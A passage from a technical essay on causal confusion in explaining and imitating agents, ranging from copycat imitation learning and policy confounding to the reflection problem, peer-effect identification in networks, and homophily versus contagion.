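Policy execution worked best. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, it performed nearly as well as imitators without the misleading input, and it selected the true causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator to produce behaviour resembling the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

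Querying the expert also identified the true causes on both tasks, but it closed only part of the gap in reward. It took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The Atari games required an extra step because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. De Haan and colleagues trained an encoder to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which ideally describe separate things such as the ball and a paddle. The encoder reduced performance somewhat. After accounting for that loss, policy execution fully removed the damage from the printed symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced it in Enduro.

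Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. An analyst who wants to explain the expert cares about agreement itself, and low reward alone doesn't show that the queries selected the wrong inputs. But low reward does show that agreement on a few selected screens doesn't prove the imitator has learned the task.

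The search also depends on disentangled inputs, in which each number describes one thing. When de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. No subset of the mixed inputs could include the car's state without also including the previous action.

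### Copying the previous action

The previous action is such a common source of confusion that it has its own literature. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have called this failure the "copycat" problem, the "inertia" problem and causal confusion. The failure arises when an imitator receives a history of observations, which it often needs because one camera frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

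A driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. An imitator that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every action correctly except setting off, but if it drove the car itself, it would never leave the light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, propose that an imitator fails in this way when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and it can easily recover past actions from its observations. Leaving past actions out of the input is therefore not enough, since two successive frames may reveal them.

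To test for copying, they trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. If the imitator copies its own past actions, its next action should be easier to predict than the expert's. It was easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator.

Their remedy trains a second network, an adversary, to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal representation and the current action. The imitator learns to make this prediction impossible. Because the adversary already has the current action, the imitator can keep whatever information the two actions share. The method also limits how much information the representation can carry.

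| Task | Ordinary imitator with history | 2019 subset search | Adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The subset search did poorly even though it could interact with the environment, which the adversarial method never did. Wen and colleagues think the search failed to disentangle the inputs. Their adversarial method has the advantage that the correlate to remove is specified in advance, and its gains in tasks with images were not significant.

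Selecting surrogates by fidelity can mean choosing a copycat. In Hopper, the ordinary imitator, which was the copycat, predicted held-out actions with an error of 0.00089 but earned only 293 points. A version with the adversary but without the limit on information earned 683 points, although its error was 0.00948, more than ten times as high. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) similarly reports that copycats have low error in both training and validation, so the problem is not overfitting.

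### Habits that an agent creates for itself

An agent can also learn misleading correlations without imitating anyone. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. It could do this by remembering the signal, but it soon settles on one path for green and another for purple. From then on, its location shows which goal is right, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

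This works until something pushes the agent off its path. When Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the right goal.

Their definition uses the do-operator. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent's representation keeps. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

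where R is the reward, or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of what happens next. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always gets +1. If somebody places an agent there without regard to the signal, it may get +1 or −1.

The problem was worse for PPO, which learns only from its latest policy's experience, than for DQN, which also reuses experience from earlier policies. With a store of 100,000 experiences, DQN still performed well when it was off its usual path, but in the T-Maze it didn't when the store held only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also helped in the T-Maze, but it wasn't enough in Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Suau and colleagues present these as partial remedies.

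Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found another partial remedy in the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)),

which compares an action's expected reward with the average for all situations that look the same to the agent. In Key2Door, even an agent that moves at random has the key 83.2% of the time when it is next to the door. Trying the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so training on Q-values mostly reinforces going to the door. The advantages are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, which gives the rarer failure more weight. Agents trained on advantages coped with new starting positions, but rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most versions of PPO do, removed the benefit. All of this evidence comes from three small grid worlds.

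Suau distinguishes policy confounding from confounding in imitation, where the learner doesn't help to create the correlation. The distinction matters for explanations too. If an agent in the T-Maze chooses its goal by location, a surrogate that uses location is faithful, and the mistake is in the agent. The same surrogate is wrong if the agent still uses the signal, even though its fidelity on the usual paths is the same. Moving the agent to the other path would show whether it uses location or the signal.

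### Randomized starts and human hints

Later methods try to find the causes without querying an expert or measuring a reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomize the state in which each demonstration starts, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. Later in a demonstration, shared history makes almost everything correlate with everything else, but the starting state has no such history, so an input unrelated to it is unlikely to be a cause. Their algorithm masks an input unless some part of the starting state correlates with both that input and the expert's next few actions.

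They prove that with unlimited data the algorithm almost never masks a true cause, assuming, among other things, that the causal graph stays the same over time. In two simulated control tasks, the algorithm's imitators performed almost as well as imitators for which a person had covered up the misleading mark, although a gap remained in one task.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for causes into the imitator, so it doesn't need disentangled inputs. The number of subsets is still a problem, because the system encodes an image as 153,600 numbers and no search can visit all 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ subsets of them.

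Other recent methods use extra input from the human demonstrator. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games, and trained imitators to concentrate their internal activity on the same parts of the screen. When the screen also showed the previous action, this raised scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier method tested. In a driving simulator, the improvement was about 8%. The method assumes that misleading features don't attract the expert's gaze, and it is not designed for copycat errors that arise over time.

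Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let people attach markers to the objects that matter and describe them in words. They give a simple proof of why demonstrations alone may not be enough. Suppose the actions are U = XW\*, where X holds the recorded inputs and W\* the weights that the person really uses. If there is some V other than zero with XV = 0, then

X(W\* + V) = XW\* = U,

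so the weights W\* + V fit the demonstrations just as well. For example, if a bowl always moves exactly as far as the cup beside it, a robot could follow the cup, the bowl or any weighted average of the two. This complete ambiguity requires an exact relationship between the inputs. Weaker correlations leave one best answer but make it harder to estimate.

In simulation, robots learned to pick up a block from the left and right sides of a table, then had to pick it up from the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL also trained its vision on extra scenes with marked objects, so some of its advantage may come from seeing more arrangements.

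These hints are useful because human demonstrators know something about their own reasons. A neural network has no gaze to record, and a person's markers show only what that person considers relevant. A surrogate built on these markers could be more plausible without being more faithful to the network.

### When the misleading input is another agent

In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the misleading input was always a copy of the previous action. Pong contains another agent, the opponent, but the search correctly kept the ball and the paddles as causes and discarded the printed symbol. The following case, in which a person or program imitates car A from its recorded driving, is therefore an inference from the assumptions of the 2019 analysis.

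Another agent's action may be a true cause of agent A's action. At the crossing, A brakes because B enters, so a correct imitator must use B's movement. A method that masked B as a distraction would introduce the causal confusion it was supposed to remove.

The other agent may instead be a mere correlate. Suppose a car in the next lane, D, brakes for the same pedestrians as A. An imitator that copies D will brake at the right times, and D will keep braking for pedestrians whatever the imitator does. This correlation, unlike the one with the brake light, therefore survives when the imitator takes over, so a road test with D present would not reveal the mistake. Policy execution couldn't distinguish watching D from watching pedestrians either, since both would earn the same reward. The mistake would appear only if D left or changed its behaviour, for example by running the same copied policy,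 in which case each car would wait for the other to brake.

The other agent's action may also be an effect of what A did earlier. Suppose car C follows A and brakes one time step after A does. If A brakes for ten steps, the rule "brake when C brakes" is wrong only in the first step and the eleventh. As with the brake light, an imitator that uses this rule never starts braking for a pedestrian. If C braked for some other reason, the imitator would brake in response, C would keep braking because the imitator had braked, and both could end up standing still on an empty road.

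These roles can overlap. B's current speed may be both a response to A's braking a moment ago and a cause of what A does next. An input that A's earlier actions affected therefore isn't necessarily a nuisance, and in the 2019 graph those actions may affect every input.

Several of the 2019 assumptions are less likely to hold when other agents are present. One assumption in the graph is that the imitator's inputs include everything the expert acts on. This is false if A and B exchange radio messages that the log omits, and then no subset of the recorded inputs is correct. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a trader who has private information, buys before prices rise, sells before they fall, and always profits. A model trained only on the trades and their results learns that every trade leads to a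 profit. When the model chooses trades itself, they are no longer based on the private information, but it still predicts a profit.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on the results of its own actions removes the error. This corrects how the model acts, but does not make it a reliable explanation of the expert's behaviour, because in the limit it learns the best policy for its own situation, which may differ from the expert's policy.

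The subset search also needs inputs that it can keep or discard separately. A measurement of another car's speed reflects both its driver's plans and the driver's reactions to A, so the search cannot keep one without the other. Rotating MountainCar's inputs artificially created the same problem.

Imitation also assumes that the environment responds to the imitator by the same rules as it did to the expert. Other agents satisfy this assumption only while their policies stay fixed. If they adapt to the imitator, P(A | do(X)) still correctly describes how the original A would respond, but a perfect copy of A may perform badly.

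Policy execution is the most vulnerable part of the method, because it assumes that the policy with the highest reward uses the same causes as the expert. Suppose B would give way to any car that failed to slow down. The recordings never show this, because A always brakes when B enters. An imitator that ignores B would avoid collisions without braking, and so get a higher reward than a faithful copy of A. The search would then discard B, even though B is the only thing A responds to. Expert queries would keep B, because they test what A does when B enters. Queries are therefore better evidence than rewards for explaining an agent, despite their failure on Atari, as long as the analyst can still query the agent.

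## Mutual influence and the reflection problem

In the original crossing, influence ran only one way, because A watched B but B took no notice of A. Often, though, each agent responds to the other, so part of what an agent does is an indirect response to its own earlier behaviour, through that behaviour's effect on its partner.

### Two agents that respond to each other

Suppose two sellers in an online market use pricing programs, and each program sets its price from its own seller's cost and the other program's price:

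a₁ = b₁a₂ + c₁x₁

a₂ = b₂a₁ + c₂x₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the prices, and x₁ and x₂ are the sellers' costs, which vary independently of each other. All four are measured as differences from their usual levels, so the equations have no constant terms. Program 1 is the agent being explained. Its policy consists of b₁, its response to the other price, and c₁, its response to its own cost.

Putting the second equation into the first gives a₁ = b₁(b₂a₁ + c₂x₂) + c₁x₁. Collecting the terms in a₁, and doing the same for a₂, gives

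a₁ = (c₁x₁ + b₁c₂x₂) / (1 − b₁b₂)

a₂ = (c₂x₂ + b₂c₁x₁) / (1 − b₁b₂).

Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate that predicts a₁ from x₁ alone. Because x₂ is unrelated to x₁, it only adds noise. The fitted slope is c₁/(1 − b₁b₂), so if b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and c₁ = 1, the slope is 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The extra 0.33 comes from feedback between the two programs. When seller 1's cost rises by $1, program 1 raises its price by $1, program 2 responds by raising its own by 50 cents, program 1 then adds another 25 cents, and so on. Program 1's increases are 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, which add up to 1.33. A quarter of its apparent sensitivity to cost therefore depends on program 2.

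The slope of 1.33 correctly predicts the effect of a cost increase in this market, but it depends on program 1's partner as well as on program 1 itself. The same program would have a slope of 1 if its partner ignored other prices (b₂ = 0) and a slope of 2 if its partner matched every price change in full (b₂ = 1).

The obvious repair is to give the surrogate the other price as a second input. That works if the equations hold exactly. But usually something outside the log also moves program 1, such as the seller's stock level. Call this u₁ and add it to the first equation. A rise in u₁ raises a₁, which raises a₂, so the other price now partly reflects program 1's own unlogged reasons. Let c₂ = 1, and let u₁ and x₂ be independent and vary by the same amount. With x₁ held fixed, a₁ varies as (u₁ + 0.5x₂)/0.75 and a₂ as (x₂ + 0.5u₁)/0.75, and the least-squares slope of a₁ on a₂ is

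(0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

The true b₁ is 0.5. The estimate of c₁ is also 0.8, although the true value is 1. Even if program 1 did not respond to the other price at all, the same regression would estimate its response at 0.4. So a surrogate can overstate a habit if it leaves out the other agent, but including that agent can make the surrogate show a response that does not exist.

### What the partner's cost can reveal

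We can recover b₁ using x₂, provided that x₂ affects program 2 directly and program 1 only through program 2's price. A $1 rise in x₂ changes a₁ by b₁c₂/(1 − b₁b₂) and a₂ by c₂/(1 − b₁b₂). Dividing the first change by the second gives b₁. In the example, a₁ rises by 0.67 and a₂ by 1.33, and the ratio is 0.5.

Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. The feedback multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, so it cancels, and u₁ does not bias the estimate as long as it is unrelated to x₂. Once b₁ is known, the analyst can subtract b₁a₂ from a₁ and regress the remainder on x₁ to find c₁.

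The condition on x₂ is essential. If program 1 also read seller 2's cost from a published price list and added 50 cents for every dollar of that cost, the ratio would be (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25), which is 0.8 again.

Moffitt (2001), in *Policy Interventions, Low-level Equilibria and Social Interactions*, considers two people who may respond to each other's characteristics as well as each other's actions. Every variable then belongs in the equations for both people's actions, so none can serve as an instrument, and the coefficients can't be determined from any amount of data. Moffitt proposes a "partial population" experiment, in which a subsidy or tax applies to only one of the two people. If the experimenter assigns it independently of everything else, they can estimate how the untreated person responds to the treated person's action, even when some unobserved influence affects both.

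Moffitt also proposes pairing people at random. If both members of a pair respond to each other with strength b, and nothing else makes their actions move together, the correlation between the unexplained parts of their actions is 2b/(1 + b²). A correlation of 0.8 then means b is 0.5. Moffitt worries that people would sort themselves into new groups after the experiment began. Programs can do that only if someone lets them choose their partners. However, two randomly paired programs may still be exposed to the same market shocks.

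### Many agents and their average

With larger groups, researchers usually assume that each agent responds to an average. For a market with many sellers, the linear-in-means model is

y = α + βȳ + γx + δx̄ + ε,

where y is one program's price, x is its seller's cost, and ȳ and x̄ are the group's average price and average cost. The term ε covers everything else and averages out to zero over a large group.

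The model separates three reasons why members of a group might behave alike. An endogenous effect (β) is a response to the others' behaviour. A contextual effect (δ) is a response to their characteristics, whatever they do. Correlated effects arise when agents behave alike because they face the same conditions or were already similar, as under homophily, and would appear as a link between the agents' ε terms. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, gives the example of a teenager who may leave high school. The effect is endogenous if the decision depends on how many schoolmates drop out, and contextual if it depends on the school's socioeconomic composition.

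Suppose there are no correlated effects. Averaging the model over the group gives ȳ = α + βȳ + (γ + δ)x̄, so

ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)x̄] / (1 − β).

The average price is thus an exact function of the average cost. Putting it back into the model gives the reduced form, which expresses the price in terms of costs alone:

y = α/(1 − β) + γx + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]x̄ + ε.

Zenou (2026) points out in *Peer vs. Network Effects* that the data supply three coefficients, but the model has four unknowns. Suppose one program responds to the market's average price and another responds to its average cost. The first has (α, β, γ, δ) = (1, 0.5, 1, 0), and the second has (2, 0, 1, 1). A market made up entirely of either program produces y = 2 + x + x̄ + ε, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

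| | Price-watcher | Cost-watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 + 0.5ȳ + x | 2 + x + x̄ |
| Price when every cost is 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Price if someone holds the others' prices at 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Price if someone holds the others' prices at 32 | 27 | 22 |

An analyst could not learn which program was in use from any amount of price and cost data. Both rules would have perfect fidelity apart from the noise, but only one would be faithful. Many other programs would also fit, because any β below 1 produces the same data when α = 2(1 − β), γ = 1 and δ = 1 − 2β. For example, a program could have β = 0.9 and a contextual effect of −0.8.

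Manski called this the reflection problem because the group average is like a blurred reflection of the individual behaviour it is supposed to explain. The problem occurs even without the usual complications of studying groups, such as common shocks or self-selection.

The log is still evidence of some interaction, since the coefficient on x̄ is 1 and would be 0 if programs took no account of each other. The reduced form is also enough for some predictions. If every seller's cost rises by $1, prices rise by $2 under both rules. But the rules give different predictions for interventions on the other programs' prices, and someone who plans to replace those programs needs to know the effects of such interventions. Knowing β isn't enough to predict these effects, because the effect of fixing one competitor's price, for example, also depends on how many competitors there are and how they respond.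 Kline and Tamer (2018), in *Some Interpretation of the Linear-In-Means Model of Social Interactions*, call the relationship between the model's parameters and the quantities that matter for policy "subtle".

Manski's paper also proves that the problem is worse when the analyst doesn't know which group each individual responds to. Suppose a researcher records students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If the researcher assumes that students respond to others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will always be consistent with students copying their group and ability having no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that students respond to everyone of the same ethnicity, and that both attributes may also affect achievement directly, the data will always be consistent with the group having no effect. Analysts of artificial agents have an advantage because they can usually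 look up what each agent observes, but they still don't know which of those observations the agent uses.

### Peers of peers

The argument so far assumed that everyone in a group responds to the same average. In *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009) instead give each individual their own list of peers, and find that this usually solves the reflection problem.

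Consider traffic-light controllers along a road, each of which observes only the junction before it. Let y be how long a controller keeps its light green and x the number of cars its sensor reports. Controller 3 follows

y₃ = α + βy₂ + γx₃ + δx₂ + ε₃,

and controllers 2 and 1 follow the same rule one junction back. Controller 3 doesn't observe x₁, so x₁ can affect y₃ only through y₂. Its effect on y₂ is βγ + δ, which combines controller 2's response to y₁ with its response to x₁. Its effect on y₃ is β(βγ + δ). The ratio of the two effects is β, just as the ratio was b₁ for the two sellers.

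The two rules that were indistinguishable in the market now produce different data. With the price-watcher's parameters, x₁ has an effect of 0.5 on y₂ and 0.25 on y₃. With the cost-watcher's parameters, it has an effect of 1 on y₂ and none on y₃.

The general result uses a matrix G. Its entry in row i and column j is 1/nᵢ if j is one of i's nᵢ peers, and 0 otherwise. Gy is then the list of everyone's average peer action, and G²x lists the average characteristics of peers of peers. The identity matrix I leaves a list unchanged. The data identify all four parameters if

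- βγ + δ ≠ 0, so that peers' characteristics have some effect on behaviour, and
- I, G and G² are linearly independent, meaning that aI + bG + cG² = 0 only when a, b and c are all zero.

If every individual has at least one peer and the matrices are linearly dependent, the data don't identify the parameters. In Manski's groups, everyone responds to the average of the whole group, so G² = G and peers of peers are the same as peers. With just two agents, G² = I, because your partner's partner is you. We could identify the parameters for the two pricing programs only because we assumed that neither program responded to the other's cost.

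Linear independence is easy to obtain. It holds if somewhere in the network i responds to j and j responds to k, but i doesn't respond to k. In a later survey, *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019) write that the method "exploits holes in the structure". Linear independence also holds for separate groups of different sizes, as long as each individual responds to the average of the others in their group. One individual has more influence on the rest of a small group than on the rest of a large one, so the strength of the feedback varies between groups.

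The 2009 paper applies the method to American secondary-school students and the friends they named in a survey, and finds that students took part in more sports, arts and social activities when their friends did. If the members of a network also share an unobserved influence, such as a school with good clubs, the method works only when I, G, G² and G³ are linearly independent. This condition holds whenever at least one pair of members is three or more links apart. It fails in a star network, where everyone else is linked only to the person at the centre.

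All this assumes that whatever formed the links doesn't also drive the behaviour. If popular students befriend each other and also join more clubs, and the researcher can't measure popularity, the estimates will be wrong no matter how many students the survey covers.

### Too many links, or too few

Identification means that an effect could be recovered from unlimited data, and recent work is less encouraging about estimating effects from the data people actually have. The 2009 paper already predicted difficulty in networks where nearly everyone is linked to everyone else. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (Wang and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the difficulty also arises in much less densely connected networks.

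When individuals have many peers, averaging leaves little variation in the instrument, the average characteristic of their peers of peers. If each individual's characteristic varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 4 peers has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average over 100 peers has one of 0.1. In a random network, an individual with 100 peers may have nearly 10,000 peers of peers, whose average has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Both averages therefore differ little from one individual to another.

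Wang and Jadbabaie study a single growing network in which everyone has about the same number of peers, d, which grows with the network, and characteristics are independent of the network. Ordinary least squares, which ignores the feedback, generally overstates a positive endogenous effect, and the error doesn't disappear as the network grows. Two-stage least squares, the standard way to use peers of peers as instruments, converges to the right answer in a random network of n individuals if d grows more slowly than √n. But its error shrinks only in proportion to d/√n, so if the number of peers doubles, the analyst needs four times as many individuals for the same accuracy.

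Randomizing the characteristic does not help. Hayes and Levin (2024), in *Peer effects in the linear-in-means model may be inestimable even when identified*, consider an experiment that treats each member of a network with the same probability. As people acquire more peers, the treated share of everyone's peers approaches that probability, so its effect becomes impossible to separate from the intercept in a regression. They simulated networks of 100 to 3,000 members, with the average number of peers growing from about 50 to about 540, and tried three standard estimators. All parameters were identified, but the errors in the estimated peer effects did not shrink as the networks grew. Levin has since described the problem as arising "irrespective of the estimation method used".

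These simulations don't contradict the more hopeful result for two-stage least squares, because the networks were much denser than that result allows (the square root of 3,000 is about 55). Hayes and Levin also found that the problem eases when individuals' characteristics are related to their positions in the network, because the average characteristics of peers then still differ from one individual to another.

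Very sparse networks have the opposite problem. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, examine networks from published economics research. In one that links members of the US Congress who attended the same institutions, the median member has no links and therefore no peers of peers. They also reanalysed a study of alliances and enmities in the Second Congo War, where there were already signs that the instrument was weak. With methods designed for weak instruments, the confidence intervals became much wider and included zero. In their analysis of random networks, peers-of-peers instruments work best at intermediate densities.

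Wang and Jadbabaie suggest replacing the average of peers' actions with the sum. Sums differ between individuals with different numbers of peers, so they don't all converge on one value, and two-stage least squares regains its usual accuracy if the numbers of peers vary enough. But an explanation of an agent has to use whichever quantity the agent responds to. If a controller responds to the average queue at neighbouring junctions, a model that uses the total because it is easier to estimate describes a different policy.

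### Shifters for trained agents

All of this research concerns people, companies or armed groups. Applying it to trained agents is an inference, and the ratio carries over best. To learn how the explained agent responds to a partner, an analyst needs something that changes the partner's action, is unrelated to other influences on the explained agent's behaviour, and affects the explained agent only through the partner's action.

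In a trained system, the analyst can often create such a shifter by adding random noise to a private input of the partner, such as the cost figure that only program 2 reads. The analyst can also give the partner a randomly chosen private goal, if its policy takes a goal as an input. If the partner's policy picks its actions at random, the logged random draws could also serve as a shifter.

The third condition is the easiest to break. In the traffic example, real cars waiting at junction 1 are a poor shifter, because they eventually drive to junction 3 and its controller detects them. Random errors in junction 1's sensor readings are better, since they change what controller 1 does and put no extra cars on the road. But if controller 1 then holds its light green for longer, it releases more cars, and these may reach junction 3 without any action by controller 2. The analyst would have to measure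 controller 3's response before those cars arrive.

An analyst can use peers of peers only where agents have limited views. In many small teams every agent observes every other, so every peer of a peer is also a direct peer. Agents that see only their neighbours do form a usable network, but if they move around, who sees whom depends on the actions that the analyst is trying to explain, as friendships do among popular students.

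Moffitt argues that an experiment can't set people's actions directly, because people choose them and would return to their equilibrium once they could adjust. When the agents are programs, the analyst may be able to overwrite the partner's action and observe the response, which leaves little need for an instrument. Shifters are more useful to an analyst who has only logs, or who can change one agent's inputs but can't control its output.

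Another advantage of artificial agents' logs is their timing. Agents that act in steps respond to what the others did a step earlier, so the two pricing equations describe where prices settle after many steps. If the log records every step, the analyst can fit program 1's price on program 2's previous price, which program 1's current price cannot have influenced. The bias returns if the log contains only daily averages, or if the unlogged influence lasts for several steps. For example, a low stock level that raised program 1's price yesterday, and program 2's price in response, is probably still raising program 1's price today.

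### Responses that are not straight lines

The equations above assume that an agent responds by the same amount per dollar whether the change is large or small, up or down. A trained policy may not respond this way. Suppose program 1 fully matches every price cut by program 2 and ignores every increase, while program 2 does not respond to program 1. A shifter that moves program 2's price up and down equally often will give a ratio of 0.5, which is the average of a full response and no response, even though program 1 never responds by half. Estimating the ratio separately for cuts and increases would reveal the real rule, but the analyst has to think of making that split.

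The average may also be the wrong summary of the other agents. Zenou reviews newer models in which people respond to particular peers, such as high achievers, instead of the group mean. A car probably responds mainly to the nearest car, so the average position of the surrounding traffic would explain very little of its behaviour.

Nonlinear responses help in some ways. Averaging a linear rule makes the average action ȳ an exact linear function of the average characteristic x̄, but averaging a nonlinear rule need not. Bramoullé and colleagues conclude in their survey that the peers-of-peers idea still works in a broad class of nonlinear models. But Manski's result about unknown groups does not depend on linearity, and nonlinearity does not remove the need for a shifter that reaches the explained agent by only one route.

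A more serious difficulty is that nonlinear equations may have several solutions, or none. Suppose cars A and B both need to cross, and each goes exactly when the other waits. Write 1 for going and 0 for waiting. The rules are then a₁ = 1 − a₂ and a₂ = 1 − a₁, so b₁ = b₂ = −1 and the denominator 1 − b₁b₂ is zero. The formula for the two sellers therefore gives no answer, but there are two solutions, one where A goes first and one where B does. The same policies and traffic can produce either outcome, and which one occurs may depend on something the log omits, such as which car arrived first.

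Moffitt regards identifying which equilibrium the data come from as harder than any identification problem in the linear model. At the crossing, a small nudge to B will usually change nothing, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that A ignores B. A nudge large enough to make B go first would make A wait. If A happened to arrive first every time in the recording, the log would show A always going and B always waiting. A surrogate fitted to that log would represent A as assertive and B as timid, although both follow the same rule.

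## Sorting and copying: traits that predict behaviour without causing it

Estimates of peer effects are biased when linked agents were already alike in some unrecorded way. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" If Joey jumps and Ian follows, Joey's example may have inspired Ian, but they may also be friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Stopping Joey from jumping would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example influenced him.

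Contagion is the effect of one agent's behaviour on another's. Latent homophily is the tendency of agents to form links because of a shared trait that the data omit. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data can't separate the two without strong assumptions.

### What a link reveals

Let Xᵢ be agent i's hidden traits, Yᵢ(t) its behaviour at time t, and Aᵢⱼ = 1 if i is linked to j. Hidden traits affect both behaviour and links. Even if no agent influences another, the causal graph then contains the path

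Yⱼ(t−1) ← Xⱼ → Aᵢⱼ ← Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t).

Both agents' traits affect whether they are linked, which makes the link what statisticians call a collider. Even if Xᵢ and Xⱼ are unrelated across all pairs of agents, they are related among linked pairs, and a study of influence between linked agents includes only those pairs.

For example, suppose half the agents on a social platform have a private instruction to be sarcastic. These agents are sarcastic in 80% of weeks and the others in 20%, independently from week to week. Agents are three times as likely to follow their own kind as the other kind, so 75% of links join two agents of the same kind. No agent reacts to another agent's posts.

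A follower is sarcastic this week with probability 0.59 if its followee was sarcastic last week, and 0.41 if not. An analyst could easily mistake this gap for influence. Controlling for the follower's own behaviour last week doesn't close the gap. Among followers who were sarcastic that week, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.61, because one week of posts is weak evidence of an agent's instructions.

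Shalizi and Thomas show that the path also stays open if the analyst adds a third agent to the graph or assumes that every relationship is linear. It closes if the recorded traits capture either every hidden influence on behaviour or every hidden influence on links.

### Influence that seems to have a direction

In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a way around this problem in a study of obesity among friends. Suppose Pat names Lee as a friend, but Lee doesn't name Pat. Any similarity between them should produce an equal association in both directions, whereas influence should run mainly from Lee to Pat. A stronger association from Lee to Pat would then be evidence of contagion.

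Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on a simulated population in which contagion was impossible because no agent's behaviour depended on any other's. Each of 400 agents had a hidden trait X between 0 and 1. Agents with similar traits were more likely to be acquainted, and each agent named one acquaintance as a friend, favouring those whose trait was near 0.5. Each agent's behaviour started at (X − 0.5)³ and rose by 0.4X at each of two later steps, with a little noise.

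Across 5,000 runs, the regression attributed more influence to the named friend than to the agent who named them in about 77% of cases. Without bias, the figure would be about 50%. The asymmetry arises because named friends tend to have more central traits than the agents who name them, and because behaviour changes with the trait at different rates in different parts of its range.

Ogburn explains why similarity can be lopsided. Lee may be the most like Pat of all the people Pat knows, while Lee knows someone who is more like Lee than Pat is.

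### Copying along sorted links

Contagion can also make a trait look like a cause of behaviour when it isn't. This is closer to the error in a surrogate that represents a response to other agents as a habit.

In the second model of Shalizi and Thomas, every agent has a fixed trait, 0 or 1, and agents with the same trait are more likely to be linked. Each agent also chooses one of two colours, at first by coin flip. At each step, a randomly selected agent picks a random neighbour and almost always copies that neighbour's colour, but very occasionally takes the opposite one. This rule does not depend on the trait.

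After 3,000 updates, one colour was visibly associated with one trait. When Shalizi and Thomas regressed colour on trait at various points in the same run, the coefficient was statistically significant in one direction and later significant in the other. In a comparison network without homophily, the coefficient stayed much closer to zero.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 agents form two separate clusters of 50, one for each trait, and copying continues until everyone in a cluster agrees. Each cluster is equally likely to settle on either colour. Half the time they settle on different colours, and the trait then predicts every agent's choice, though which trait goes with which colour is chance. In the simulated network, some links cross between the clusters, so the colours keep spreading and the association can reverse.

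Ordinary significance tests are misleading here because they count 100 independent choices. Ogburn gives the effective sample size of n dependent observations as

n / (1 + b/σ²),

where σ² is the variance of one observation and b is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of different observations, divided by n. With two unanimous clusters of 50, b is 49σ², so the 100 agents provide as much information as two independent ones.

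A surrogate for a single agent can't use that agent's fixed traits, because they never vary in its log. These traits can mislead when an analyst pools the logs of many agents and includes each one's vendor, model or role as an input. Suppose coding agents from two vendors mostly work with agents from their own vendor, and each uses whatever software library its last collaborator used. An analyst might conclude from the surrogate that the first vendor's agents prefer a particular library, even though an agent from the second vendor would use the same library if it took over the same job with the same collaborators.

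Vendor does matter in that it affects which agents work together. Moving an agent to the other vendor's teams would change its choice of library. But this effect depends on which library those teams use, so it could reverse next month. Shalizi and Thomas argue that such a reversal makes it hard to call the trait even an indirect cause of a particular choice.

The surrogate would predict better if its inputs included each collaborator's library, recorded just before the agent chose its own. The copying rule depends only on that library, so vendor adds nothing to the prediction. A single snapshot of everyone's current choices is less useful, because the collaborator may have switched libraries since the agent copied it.

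Taken together, the two models suggest a general pattern, which Shalizi and Thomas extend to a third case.

| What is present | What it can look like |
|---|---|
| Homophily, and a trait that affects behaviour | Contagion |
| Homophily and contagion | A trait that affects behaviour |
| Contagion, and a trait that affects behaviour | Homophily |

### Measuring, splitting and bounding

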